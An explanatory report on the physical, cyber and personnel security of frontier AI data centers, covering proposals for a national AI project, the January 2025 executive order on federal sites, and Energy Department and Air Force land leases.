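One of the operators thought that someone could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months, perhaps a year, partly because replacement parts can take years to arrive. Harris and Harris put the cost of a fix at a few hundred thousand dollars, or 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the facility's value of about $2 billion. The public version omits the method and the component, so outsiders cannot check the claim. But a cheap attack could plausibly lead to long repairs at any site that depends on a few large, scarce machines.

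RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights, but Harris and Harris argue that sabotage can lead to theft. If an attacker disables the secure site during a race, the developer has to stop work or move to a less secure building, where the weights are easier to steal. They concede that this does not apply if the developer can wait, since keeping a copy of the weights safe is relatively easy.

They reported several other weaknesses:

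- **Management chips.** A small controller on each server monitors temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. It has privileged access to the rest of the machine, and one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of these chips.
- **Electrical equipment.** Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could hide a way in for saboteurs.
- **Emanations.** The investigators watched a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its power consumption alone. They also think some states may be able to extract weights directly from such signals, but the evidence is redacted.
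- **Software.** A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights. According to the researcher, the company left them unfixed for months.

OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated, according to *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Harris and Harris go further than this evidence when they say China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories. The public version of their report supports that mainly with the judgment of anonymous former officials. Harris and Harris also told Perrigo that attackers had stolen intellectual property from one AI data center, but they did not name the company.

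The security plan based on these findings requires new buildings. Protection against TEMPEST attacks, for instance, requires keeping servers away from the inner and outer walls, which changes the layout of the whole campus. Several teams were studying whether an existing data center could be made secure enough, and their preliminary answer was no. One expert estimated that even SL4 was 18 months to two years away. Harris and Harris therefore wanted to break ground within months on a secure one-gigawatt site far from any city.

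They wanted cleared staff but thought government clearances took too long and missed too much, so they would also accept private background checks of equal quality. They were the only ones of the three to discuss foreign researchers in detail. A senior researcher told them that well over half of frontier laboratory researchers were born abroad. They suggested expanding Limited Access Authorization, which lets selected noncitizens see some classified information. However, current Pentagon rules for contractors limit these authorizations to Secret and exclude intelligence information, so using them for a project protected at TS/SCI would require a new rule.

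The Energy Department would probably supervise the project, but companies would run it, because most of the specialists doubted that the government could manage such fast-moving work. Private investors would pay to make the models more capable and would receive a share of the revenue from any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI. Large cloud companies already expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and Harris and Harris expected the project to cost significantly more than that each year.

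Unlike the other two proposals, theirs includes offensive operations. Their interviewees insisted that defenses alone would fail, so the project would have a counterintelligence arm that disrupts rival AI programs. Perrigo writes that the report argues neither for nor against a national project. That is its formal position, and many of its recommendations would apply without such a project, but most of the text is about how to make one succeed.

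| | Situational Awareness | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Isolated and guarded like a military base | Not specified | New and remote |
| Staff | Clearances and constant monitoring | Not specified | Clearances or equivalent private vetting |
| Compartments | Strict, for all research | Not specified | Major decisions closely held |
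| Counterintelligence | Staff monitoring and NSA testing | Not specified | Offensive operations against rivals |
| Construction standard | SCIFs for researchers, none named for server halls | Not specified | None named; intelligence agencies help with the design |
| Legal basis | Contracts or a joint venture, with a role for Congress | New contracting authority and DX ratings | Executive orders, with Congress approving major funding |
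| Budget | Trillions of dollars | No figure | Well over $300 billion a year, much of it private |
| Foreign staff | Not specified | Not specified | Expanded access for selected noncitizens |
| Public access to models | After the most dangerous period | Not specified | Release of models that are safe to sell |

### Would a national project provoke rivals?

Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the power use of a project this size would reveal it. Intelligence specialists told them that splitting the project between states to hide it would leave the links between sites too exposed. China would therefore know about the project from the start.

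Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in March 2025 that a Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerous because rivals would try to sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In their view, a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance will sabotage the rival's project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centers. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter both sides from racing. To keep it stable, they recommend clear warnings about what would trigger escalation, data centers far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what happens inside.

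Everyone in this debate who discusses location favors remote sites, but openness is hard to reconcile with a SCIF. A deeper conflict is that deterrence of this kind works only while each side can still damage the other's project. A state that began building an impregnable site would give its rivals a reason to attack before it was finished. The three authors object to the race and to invulnerability, but they do want weights protected from terrorists.

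Harris and Harris reply that the provocation already exists. They argue that China is spying on the laboratories and that a private company close to superintelligence would alarm Beijing as much as a public program would. They cite a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI, announced within days of OpenAI's Stargate data center venture. They also hope to make attacks traceable, so that attackers would expect retaliation.

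This answer is good for the last stage of a race, when any leading developer would be a target, but less convincing for the years before that. A declared state program reveals its purpose and gives an adversary one place to attack, whereas a commercial campus also serves ordinary customers. The objection is stronger against Harris and Harris's version than against Aschenbrenner's because theirs adds offensive operations.

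### Who would control the result

A secure national project would put a very powerful technology in the hands of a few people. Harris and Harris acknowledge that an official appointed for four years could end up with more power than any leader in history. Tight security makes the problem worse because restricting information to a small group leaves few people who could notice abuse and object.

Aschenbrenner argues that without a government project, a chief executive would hold the same power with fewer constraints. He says courts, elections and military norms have long restrained the US government, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also wants to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress and even the vice president, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's leaders.

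Harris and Harris drew on the rules for launching nuclear weapons. They proposed that several leaders would have to approve major decisions and that nobody would use the most persuasive models alone. Researchers could report problems directly to the overseers, and whistleblowers would be protected. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes similar protections and adds formal channels for dissent and an emergency pause that either technical staff or leaders could start.

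These replies make a fair case that private control is no safer, but they don't show that the proposed checks would work. The nuclear comparison is weakest on this point, as Harris and Harris partly acknowledge, because a launch officer has very few possible actions, while someone with access to a general-purpose AI can ask it for almost anything. Kuiken's preference for American over Chinese control leaves open who in Washington would be in charge.

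### Would it slow research?

Aschenbrenner treats the slowdown from tighter security as a collective problem. A laboratory that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone may lose to competitors, but the country is better off if every laboratory accepts it, because 90 percent of the speed with the secrets intact is worth more than full speed with everything stolen. He adds that tightening security gradually would hurt less than a sudden crackdown later.

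The argument is sound if the slowdown is about 10 percent, but he offers that number as an illustration, not an estimate. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* predicts that a national project would need more security than most SCIFs have, including servers with no outside connection. Researchers who rely on public software would lose easy access to it. If more than half of the researchers were born abroad and many could not get clearances, losing them could by itself slow the work by far more than 10 percent. Harris and Harris take the risk seriously and want public support for tools that make secure work more convenient. They expect some researchers to refuse to leave San Francisco for a remote, closely watched site, but think many of the best would go because they regard the work as a calling.

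### An allied partnership instead

In July 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in a US-led public-private partnership. The partnership would be one of four institutions, alongside national regulation of frontier AI, an international inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries whose rules have been certified. Countries would join mainly to get access to those chips.

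Belfield argues that such a partnership would be more legitimate and less adversarial than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. It would also be harder for one faction to capture, which partly addresses the concern about concentrated power. But more people would have access. Each member would bring its own staff, vetting system and risk of leaks, and the US government would have to decide which compartments to open to them. China would still be outside the partnership, so the risk of provocation would fall only if the Chinese government believed the project was peaceful or accepted the inspections.

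Belfield's proposal has more in common with Situational Awareness than it seems to. Aschenbrenner also wanted to involve Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, following the secret wartime agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt to pool their nuclear work. He proposed offering other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Belfield puts more weight on shared rules and inspection, and expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which would be too late on Aschenbrenner's timetable.

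### What had happened by late 2026

As of May 21, 2026, the government had not started Aschenbrenner's project, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no president had used the Defense Production Act, the law for directing industry toward national defense, to create such a project. The review also judged that looser export controls and commercial deals ran against the security response he had expected. He predicted the project for 2027 or 2028, so it could still happen. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, which Fortune put at $1.5 billion in 2025.

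The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission moved on to other priorities but did not renounce the idea, as far as its published headlines show. According to ANI, the top recommendation in its November 2025 report was a new federal body for economic statecraft. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the Commission also called for a large program in quantum technology. Kuiken, by then vice chair, was still arguing for urgency in September 2026, when the Commission publicized his warning about how fast China was building data centers.

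Harris and Harris told Perrigo that the full version of their report had circulated in the White House. Companies have since built the gigawatt of data center capacity that Harris and Harris wanted, at New Carlisle, but as a commercial site. Congress has asked for a study of a secure government environment for AI but has not funded one. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) found in June that no federal agency was responsible for analyzing new threats to data centers or leading the response to an attack on one.

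## The January 2025 order on AI data centers at federal sites

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order offered to lease federal land to companies, which would build and own data centers there at their own expense and accept security conditions along with many others. By contrast, the AI program that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had requested from Congress in late 2024 would have been government-funded. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), as the order is titled, takes up 21 pages in the Federal Register and is mostly about electricity and permits.

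### Which data centers and sites the order covered

The order defined a frontier AI data center as one capable of producing, within a reasonable time, a model that would "approximately match or surpass the state of the art" of its day, in either performance or the computing power used to develop it. The definition set no threshold in megawatts or chips, so it would not have gone out of date as sites grew. Meeting it triggered some of the order's security and supply-chain obligations, according to *Biden's Executive Order On Advancing United States Leadership In AI Infrastructure* (2025), a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn. Because the definition depended on training capacity, a modest building that only ran a finished frontier model for customers could fall outside it, although a thief could steal the same weights there.

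The order also defined "lab-security measures" as steps against physical, cyber or other threats that could disrupt a data center's operation, compromise the integrity of the information and assets inside, or allow unauthorized access to them. The definition covers sabotage as well as theft, so it is broader than RAND's scale. But the order uses the term only once more, in the list of documents that applicants had to submit.

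The defense and energy secretaries each had to look for at least three data center sites on their departments' land. The order listed ten characteristics to favor, such as suitable terrain, nearby high-voltage lines and clean air. Robust security was not on the list, although Winston & Strawn's summary includes it among the criteria. The only item about national security was that a data center should not compromise other national security interests. The departments were also to favor sites with fast telecommunications links and sites near communities that wanted a data center, whereas Harris and Harris wanted a site far from any city.

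Each department then had to confirm that it could legally lease the land. The order calls sites with this confirmation "cleared," a term unrelated to security clearances.

| Target date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites |
| March 31, 2025 | The two departments invite proposals, for no more than 30 days |
| June 30, 2025 | They announce the winners and finish the framework for leases |
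| End of 2025 | Agencies issue all the permits needed for construction |
| January 1, 2026 | Developers start building |
| January 14, 2026 | Defense issues regulations on protecting hardware |
| December 31, 2027 | The sites run at full capacity |

Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), another law firm's briefing, called the timetable ambitious because projects of this kind often take years to get permits and start construction. The timetable also posed a difficulty for security, because a developer that kept to it would have broken ground two weeks before the hardware regulations were due. The design of a SCIF, by contrast, must be approved before construction begins.

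### The security terms of a lease

The security of these sites would have depended mostly on documents that had not yet been written. The order specified what the two secretaries had to achieve through the leases, as far as the law and the public interest allowed, and left most of the detail to others.

A developer would have agreed to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security that covered everything on the site, including model weights. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST and NIST's AI Safety Institute, had to choose them from existing standards, in consultation with the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The choice was supposed to reflect NIST's guidance under two earlier orders, one from 2021 on federal cybersecurity and Biden's main AI order of October 2023. The AI Safety Institute also had to write new security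 guidelines for training and running frontier models. Neither task had its own deadline, but the lease framework, due on June 30, 2025, would have been hard to finish without the standards. This work lost part of its basis within a week, when Trump repealed the 2023 order on his first day in office (Shivaram, 2025, *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*).

The order was firmer about computing hardware. The defense secretary had one year to issue regulations for hardware on military land, with penalties for violations and a review at least once a year. The energy secretary had to impose essentially the same rules on Energy Department land, as far as the law allowed. The regulations had to include FedRAMP's high-impact standards, the only existing security baseline the order names. RAND also lists FedRAMP High at SL4, but only as one of many requirements. FedRAMP is a program for cloud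 services, so the Defense Department would have had to work out what its standards mean for a private company's chips.

The order links these regulations to "subsection 4(g)(iv)", a criterion for choosing among applicants that sets no requirements. The drafters probably meant 4(h)(iv), the lease term on technical standards. They made the same mistake when referring to the clean power term, which suggests that they relettered the section and missed some references. A developer facing a penalty might have disputed which subsection the order meant.

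The order's personnel measures were its weakest part. Applicants had to propose their own rules on access to the site and its materials, and the departments had to consider each applicant's security measures when choosing winners, but no clause set a minimum, such as a background check. Owners and operators also had to report who was investing in the site and in the models on it, and to limit the involvement of anyone the defense or energy secretary objected to on national security grounds. This veto covered people as well as their money, so it went further than RAND's advice at SL4 to vet investors. However, it would have worked only against people the government already suspected, and the main purpose of vetting is to find people it doesn't yet suspect.

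Anyone who owned or operated a frontier data center on federal land would also have signed a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, through the AI Safety Institute, on joint research and evaluations. These could cover any model that a company developed, ran or stored at the site, and would assess national security risks and other significant risks. A separate term called for recurring assessments of the models' implications for national security and committed owners and operators to give the government access to the models for national security work, on terms at least as good as market terms.

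Neither term set out what would happen if a model turned out to be dangerous, and the order gave the government no power to stop a training run or block a release because of a bad result. The obligation also fell on the data center's owner or operator, who might not be the model's developer. At a site like New Carlisle, Amazon might have signed the memorandum for Anthropic's models.

No agency was responsible for approving a site before it opened, as an accrediting official is for a SCIF. The department that owned the land would have handled enforcement through the lease and any penalties in the hardware regulations.

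### What the order did not require

The order does not mention SCIFs, ICD 705 or any other construction standard for classified facilities. It also does not mention Top Secret or compartmented information, or require equivalent protection. The Commerce Department could have added such rules when it chose the technical standards, but it was not obliged to. The Director of National Intelligence, whose office wrote ICD 705, would have been part of the discussion about those standards.

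The order did not require an air gap, and some of its provisions would have made one harder to maintain. It favored sites with fast network connections and required owners or operators to plan how to offer spare computing capacity to startups and small firms. This would have brought outside customers onto the site, and an owner that wanted to reach RAND's SL4 would have needed separate rooms or buildings for them.

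The government would not have held the model weights. Winning applicants could own the facilities, while the government kept the land. The selection criteria included plans for commercializing what a company developed at the site, and the order gave model weights as an example. The government would have used the models for national security work much as a customer would.

### Land and permits in return for security and clean power

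According to a fact sheet from Biden's White House, developers would get sites large enough for gigawatt-scale data centers, agency staff dedicated to their permits, an early start on environmental analysis, and help with transmission lines. In return, they would pay the full cost of construction and operation, strengthen lab security, take part in model evaluations, pay prevailing wages, and buy an appropriate share of chips made in the United States. They would also bring enough new clean power online to meet the data center's entire demand. The order defined this last condition far more exactly than the security terms, requiring the clean supply to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour.

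The government's bargaining power depended on how much companies wanted the land. In a statement included in Bisnow's *Biden Issues Executive Order Freeing Up Federal Land For Data Centers*, Raj Joshi of Moody's Ratings said federal sites would reduce the permitting burden but electricity would remain a key constraint. A company could avoid all the lease conditions by building on private land, and many might have done so if the security terms had been strict enough to stop a capable state attacker.

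Environmental and consumer groups objected mainly to the order's use of federal land and its fast permitting. In Friends of the Earth's *Biden Administration’s Move to Expand Data Centers for AI*, Karen Orenstein, the group's climate and energy justice director, called the fast-tracking unwise because more data centers would worsen the climate crisis and raise electricity bills. Emily Peterson-Cassin of the activist group Demand Progress called the order a giveaway to big technology companies, according to Bisnow, and thought its consumer protections were too weak. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also criticized the order.

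Republicans liked the order's faster permits and use of federal land, which these groups opposed. Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden’s AI and Energy Order* (2025) reported that Republicans saw some of their own goals in both. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) noted that the clean power conditions were the obstacle, since they resembled climate policies that Trump had said he would revoke.

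Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* warned that the rush to issue permits could let projects skip environmental review, and that strict demands on applicants, including robust security, could favor the largest companies or deter investors. The second objection is plausible, because a large company can spread the cost of guards and security engineers over far more computing capacity. The order already partly addressed this by directing the departments to choose at least one qualified consortium of small or medium-sized organizations, if any applied. But such a consortium would have had less money to protect its model weights against the same attackers.

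### Revocation and what replaced the order

Trump at first seemed willing to keep the order. Shivaram reported on January 24, 2025, that Trump wanted to open federal land to data centers. The Energy Department pursued the idea in April by asking companies about 16 possible sites, after the March 31 deadline for inviting proposals had passed. The department's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) kept the targets of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, but cited Trump's AI order of January 23 instead of Biden's. In the request, the department dealt with security mainly by asking companies what physical and cybersecurity challenges they foresaw.

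On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). One sentence in it revoked Biden's order, almost six months before the hardware regulations were due. The White House explained in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that the old order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Biden's order did contain clean power requirements, as well as labor and community terms, but it had no diversity rules for developers. The explanation doesn't mention the security terms, so they may have been dropped only because they were in the same document. But the administration had already repealed the 2023 order, which dealt with AI testing, so it may not have wanted the evaluation memorandum either.

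The new order kept none of the security terms. It has no cyber or physical standards for developers, no rules for protecting hardware or weights, no limits on investors and no model evaluations. It mentions security in only a few places. A project that protects national security can qualify for the order's benefits, and agencies must identify existing financial support in a way consistent with national security. Leases on military land are "subject to security and force protection considerations" (force protection means keeping troops and bases safe). This wording lets the defense secretary add security terms to a lease but does not require any.

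The new order also drops the clean power condition. It covers AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, including those that only run models for users, and many of its benefits extend to private land. Biden had wanted developers to pay for everything, but the new order requires the Commerce Department to launch a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. A company could therefore receive more from the government than under Biden's order while promising less on security.

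In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 brought back government evaluation of models in another form. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. Biden's memorandum covered a wider range of risks but would have bound only companies on federal land, whereas the 2026 framework is open to developers anywhere. The 2026 order does not authorize mandatory licensing, and its security conditions apply to the government's access to a model, not to the data center where the developer keeps the weights.

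Plans to lease federal land continued after Biden's order ended. The Air Force cited Trump's orders when it offered land on its bases in October 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. Without Biden's common terms, each department could decide how much security to require in its leases.

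## Energy Department and military land for AI data centers

The Energy Department is leasing plots of its land to private developers for AI data centers. The security of a data center on one of these plots depends mostly on the lease and the developer, even though the department inherited much of its land from the nuclear weapons program and still keeps guard forces at its nuclear sites.

Trump continued the site search that Biden's order had begun. On April 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy announced 16 candidate sites and a plan to put data centers next to new power plants (*DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025). On July 24, a day after Trump revoked Biden's order, the department cut the list to four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (*DOE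 Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025).

### Progress at the four sites

The Energy Department issued separate solicitations for the four sites. Its nuclear energy office handled Idaho, its science and cleanup offices handled Oak Ridge, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, handled Savannah River.

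| Site | Solicitation | Developer | Planned power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah | November 2025 | Brookfield (data center), NextEra (power) | 1.8 GW campus, 2 GW of gas plants, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Lease not yet complete in August 2026 |
| Savannah River | September 2025 | Amentum, with DC BLOX | 1 GW data center, about 2 GW of gas and later nuclear power | Lease talks from July 2026 |
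| Oak Ridge | September 2025 | None | None fixed | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |
| Idaho | September 2025 | None known | None fixed | Selection planned for December 2025 |

Paducah is the furthest along. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a private investment of more than $100 billion on part of a former uranium enrichment site. Brookfield will develop and operate the data center campus, and the power company NextEra will build and own the plants that supply it. Construction should finish in 2031. The electricity contract still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator when the department announced the project in July 2026.

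The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River. The agency's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) states that this is not a final award, and that any agreement depends on permits and on safety and security evaluations. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) adds that Amentum's consortium includes DC BLOX, which builds digital infrastructure.

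Oak Ridge received proposals by the December 1, 2025, deadline, but the department is not pursuing them. In *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, Pounds quotes a department spokesman who said the department had not yet decided whether Oak Ridge would host large data centers. He said it would focus on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio, which was not one of the four sites. He gave no other reason for the change.

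The Idaho solicitation offered the most land. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* lists about 44,000 acres there, compared with 3,103 acres in ten tracts at Savannah River. After the department's briefing for developers, the law firm Hogan Lovells put the Idaho figure at up to 100,000 acres. The land includes a tract where the reactor company NuScale planned a power plant before canceling the project in 2023, according to the Exchange Monitor. The department expected to choose developers by December 19, 2025, but it appears not to have publicly announced any selections.

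*DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the lease terms for Idaho. A developer would get 6 to 18 months for planning and permits, one to two years for construction, and at least ten years of operation, with possible renewals. The developer would pay for the lease mainly in cash and would also pay to remove the data center at the end. The Oak Ridge solicitation sets out the same three periods and also lets the government keep the buildings without paying for them when the lease ends.

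The Department of Energy's April 2025 schedule has slipped by years. In late August 2026, eight months after construction was due to start, the department was still working on the Paducah lease, and Amentum had been in talks for a month. Construction had therefore probably not begun at any of the four sites. Meanwhile, Amazon more than doubled the number of working buildings at New Carlisle. A company in a hurry to train a frontier model would have had little reason to wait for federal land.

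### Security in the Oak Ridge solicitation

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the solicitation for Oak Ridge, contains the most detailed security terms. These terms no longer apply to any active project, and the leases at Paducah and Savannah River may be stricter. But the terms show what security requirements one part of the department considered sufficient for a private AI data center next to a national laboratory.

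The department offered two tracts and described both as having "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions", apart from some coordination with neighbors. The first is outside the laboratory's fence, and a state highway divides it into parcels of about 73 and 22 acres. The second is in an industrial park, on and around the site of the K-25 plant, which enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. The developer would share roads there with other businesses, next to a museum and a visitor center that are open to the public every day.

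Part of the K-25 tract is also a national historical park. The department presumed that a new building there would have to "be constructed to draw attention" and convey the enormous scale of the old plant, particularly from the public viewing platform. This would conflict with any effort to hide the layout of a secure facility.

**Fences and guards.** If the government considers a "fence or boundary demarcation" necessary, the tenant pays for it and the government approves the type. The lease requirements don't mention guards, so the tenant has to arrange its own protection. The tenant is also forbidden to do anything that harms the security of the department's own site.

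Each developer had to propose a security plan covering cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. The department would then help refine it "based on existing standards", but did not specify which ones. The lease requirements do not include FedRAMP High, which Biden's order had named. The department could keep reviewing security for the life of the lease, demand changes, and end the lease if a serious risk remained, but these powers work only if it knows what to look for.

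The order of events also weakens the government's position. Under the solicitation, the department would refine the plan with the "selectee", defined as a developer that has already signed a binding lease. By then the department has committed itself, so strict new demands could lead to a dispute over cost. At Savannah River, by contrast, an agreement depends on the outcome of security evaluations.

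The rules on foreign ownership are the most specific. A developer must be a US entity with majority domestic ownership and control, so a foreign investor can still hold a large minority stake. The department reviews the developer and its project team for foreign influence and can exclude a person or company. The developer must report changes in foreign ownership within 15 business days of learning about them. Nobody can appeal the department's decision.

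The solicitation also bars any "entity of concern", a category that includes companies on either the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports. The ban covers every participant in the project, but the solicitation doesn't specify whether it would cover an AI company that only rented computing from the tenant.

**Equipment from adversary countries.** The lease requirements contain no general ban on equipment from adversary countries. Developers had to say which materials would come from abroad, and the department could favor developers that used domestic components. A supplier on one of the blacklists might count as a participant, but many makers of power controllers, transformers and optical parts are on no list. Harris and Harris had warned about this kind of equipment a few months earlier. The supply-chain part of the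 security plan could address the problem if the developer proposed strict enough rules.

Neither the lease requirements nor the instructions for proposals mention clearances, background checks for data center staff, or model weights, and neither sets a construction standard like ICD 705. A developer could include all of these in its security plan, but its proposal could be complete without them.

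A developer would have improved its chances more by offering higher rent than by adding security. The solicitation ranks five factors. Payment to the government and the developer's finances together count for more than the other three combined. The developer's experience comes next, and the project description and project plan tie for last. Converted to percentages, this ranking would give the project plan less than a sixth of the total. Security is one of the plan's 17 elements, so if they were weighted equally, it would count for less than 1 percent. The department did not plan to score proposals that mechanically, however, and a serious risk could still disqualify a developer.

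The terms are thin partly because the Oak Ridge solicitation describes a real estate transaction outside the federal procurement rules. The government would not be buying anything, so the lease would not include the usual contract clauses on protecting government information. Those clauses might come later if the Oak Ridge laboratory bought computing from the tenant, but they would cover only the government's own data. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, described the offer more broadly, as "more than a ground lease" and a chance to form partnerships with the national laboratories, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*.

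### What the land provides and what the tenant must build

A federal reservation does provide some things that would be expensive or impossible to get elsewhere:

| | From the site | From the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Large tracts at Idaho and Savannah River, much less at Oak Ridge | Placing sensitive buildings away from the edge |
| Guards | Forces that protect the department's own facilities | Guards for the data center, unless the lease provides them |
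| Outside checks | Reviews of foreign influence and, at Oak Ridge, of security | Vetting of staff and customers |
| Buildings | Cleared or partly cleaned-up land, leased as it stands | Walls, alarms, shielding and access control |
| Computers | Nothing | Secure networks, hardware checks and protection of the weights |
| Utilities | Varies by site | Connections, and usually new power plants |

Developers leasing land in Idaho would not get to use the Energy Department's power network, its water rights or a fiber connection, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. The law firm says the department has encouraged earlier tenants there to sign separate service contracts with the company that runs the laboratory, which might be a practical way to pay for trained guards or emergency crews. Another law firm, Perkins Coie, warns bidders at all four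 sites about possible contamination from decades of nuclear work. The land comes "as is", so a developer may have to deal with soil problems before starting on a secure foundation.

Federal land helps secure a data center most against an armed break-in. The Savannah River Site covers 310 square miles, so strangers stand out more than they would beside a suburban highway. Guards already on site could also respond faster than a county sheriff, provided the lease or a side agreement requires them to. A tenant would have to find out whether the department's guards could meet the response times for SCIFs at its plot, and whether they would leave their nuclear duties to do so.

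Distance also makes it harder to eavesdrop on electromagnetic emanations. The average Savannah River tract is about 310 acres, and if it were square, a building in the middle would be roughly 1,800 feet from the edge. The larger Oak Ridge parcel would leave only about 900 feet, with a public highway on one side. These distances are upper limits, since a gigawatt of computing would fill much of the land. A TEMPEST reviewer would also want to know who controls the area beyond the plot, and control of that area is the main advantage of a large reservation.

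Federal land offers almost no protection against theft over a network. An attacker in another country who takes over an administrator's account can reach a server in Idaho as easily as one in Chicago. RAND's measures against this kind of theft, such as caps on outgoing data, all operate inside the building. The land also does almost nothing to stop a bribed technician, who has a badge and can walk through the gate.

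The department's right of entry could complicate security. At Oak Ridge, government staff and agents could enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, which is sensible for a landlord with a nuclear laboratory next door. But RAND wants no outside party to have access to the place where a company keeps its weights, and the rules for SCIFs require an escort for uncleared visitors. A tenant could solve this by negotiating a locked inner zone with its own entry rules, if the department accepted this in the lease.

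The Savannah River project would eventually move from gas to nuclear power. This would bring more guards, because US regulators normally require armed protection at commercial power reactors. Their job would be to protect the reactor and its fuel. They might also deter an attack on the data center, but it would have to operate for years before they arrived.

A secure federal site can suit a secure data center, and the better sites could reduce the cost of guards and of keeping outsiders at a distance. But a purpose-built SL5 site, which the Institute for Progress has proposed, would still need nearly all of its security features designed into the buildings and computers from the start.

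### Customers and frontier weights

How much security these data centers need depends on what the tenants' customers do with the chips. Ordinary commercial protection may be enough if they run weather forecasts or company chatbots on published models, but if one of them trains a frontier model, the data center will hold weights that a foreign state would try hard to steal.

The public announcements name no customers for either project. The Paducah notice refers to artificial intelligence and high-performance computing, broad terms that cover many kinds of work. Brookfield and Amentum are not AI developers, so they will presumably rent the capacity to others. Frontier model weights could end up at either site, and 1 to 1.8 gigawatts, roughly the scale of New Carlisle or larger, would be enough to attract a leading laboratory.

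To judge whether a project at Oak Ridge would be financially viable, the Energy Department required developers to describe who would use the data center, for how long, and what they would do if a major customer left. The department could have used the same information to set security requirements, for example by requiring SL4 before any customer brought in a frontier model. The lease requirements include no such condition. They do require the department's written approval for subleases, but a customer can rent computing time without subleasing land.

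The government might lease land to a developer, which rents a hall to a cloud company, which rents chips to an AI laboratory. Only the developer would have signed the lease and its security plan. The laboratory would know the most about what its weights are worth, but might have no direct agreement with the government. To close this gap, the lease would have to require the developer to impose the same security terms on its customers.

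The Energy Department's aims for one tract near Oak Ridge National Laboratory included secure computing for the laboratory from as early as October 2028. The project had to be viable without government business, so a developer could not have counted on the government to pay for expensive protection.

### Land on military bases

In October 2025 the Air Force offered land for AI data centers at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, Robins in Georgia, and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. It would rather keep the data centers outside its own security. Private companies would finance, build, own and run them and pay rent in cash or in kind, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*

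The projects must reach at least 100 megawatts, in phases if necessary. They are meant mainly for commercial customers, and the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees that it will use them itself. An Air Force unit that wanted to rent computing there would negotiate a separate agreement. The guidance doesn't rule out frontier models or set conditions for them.

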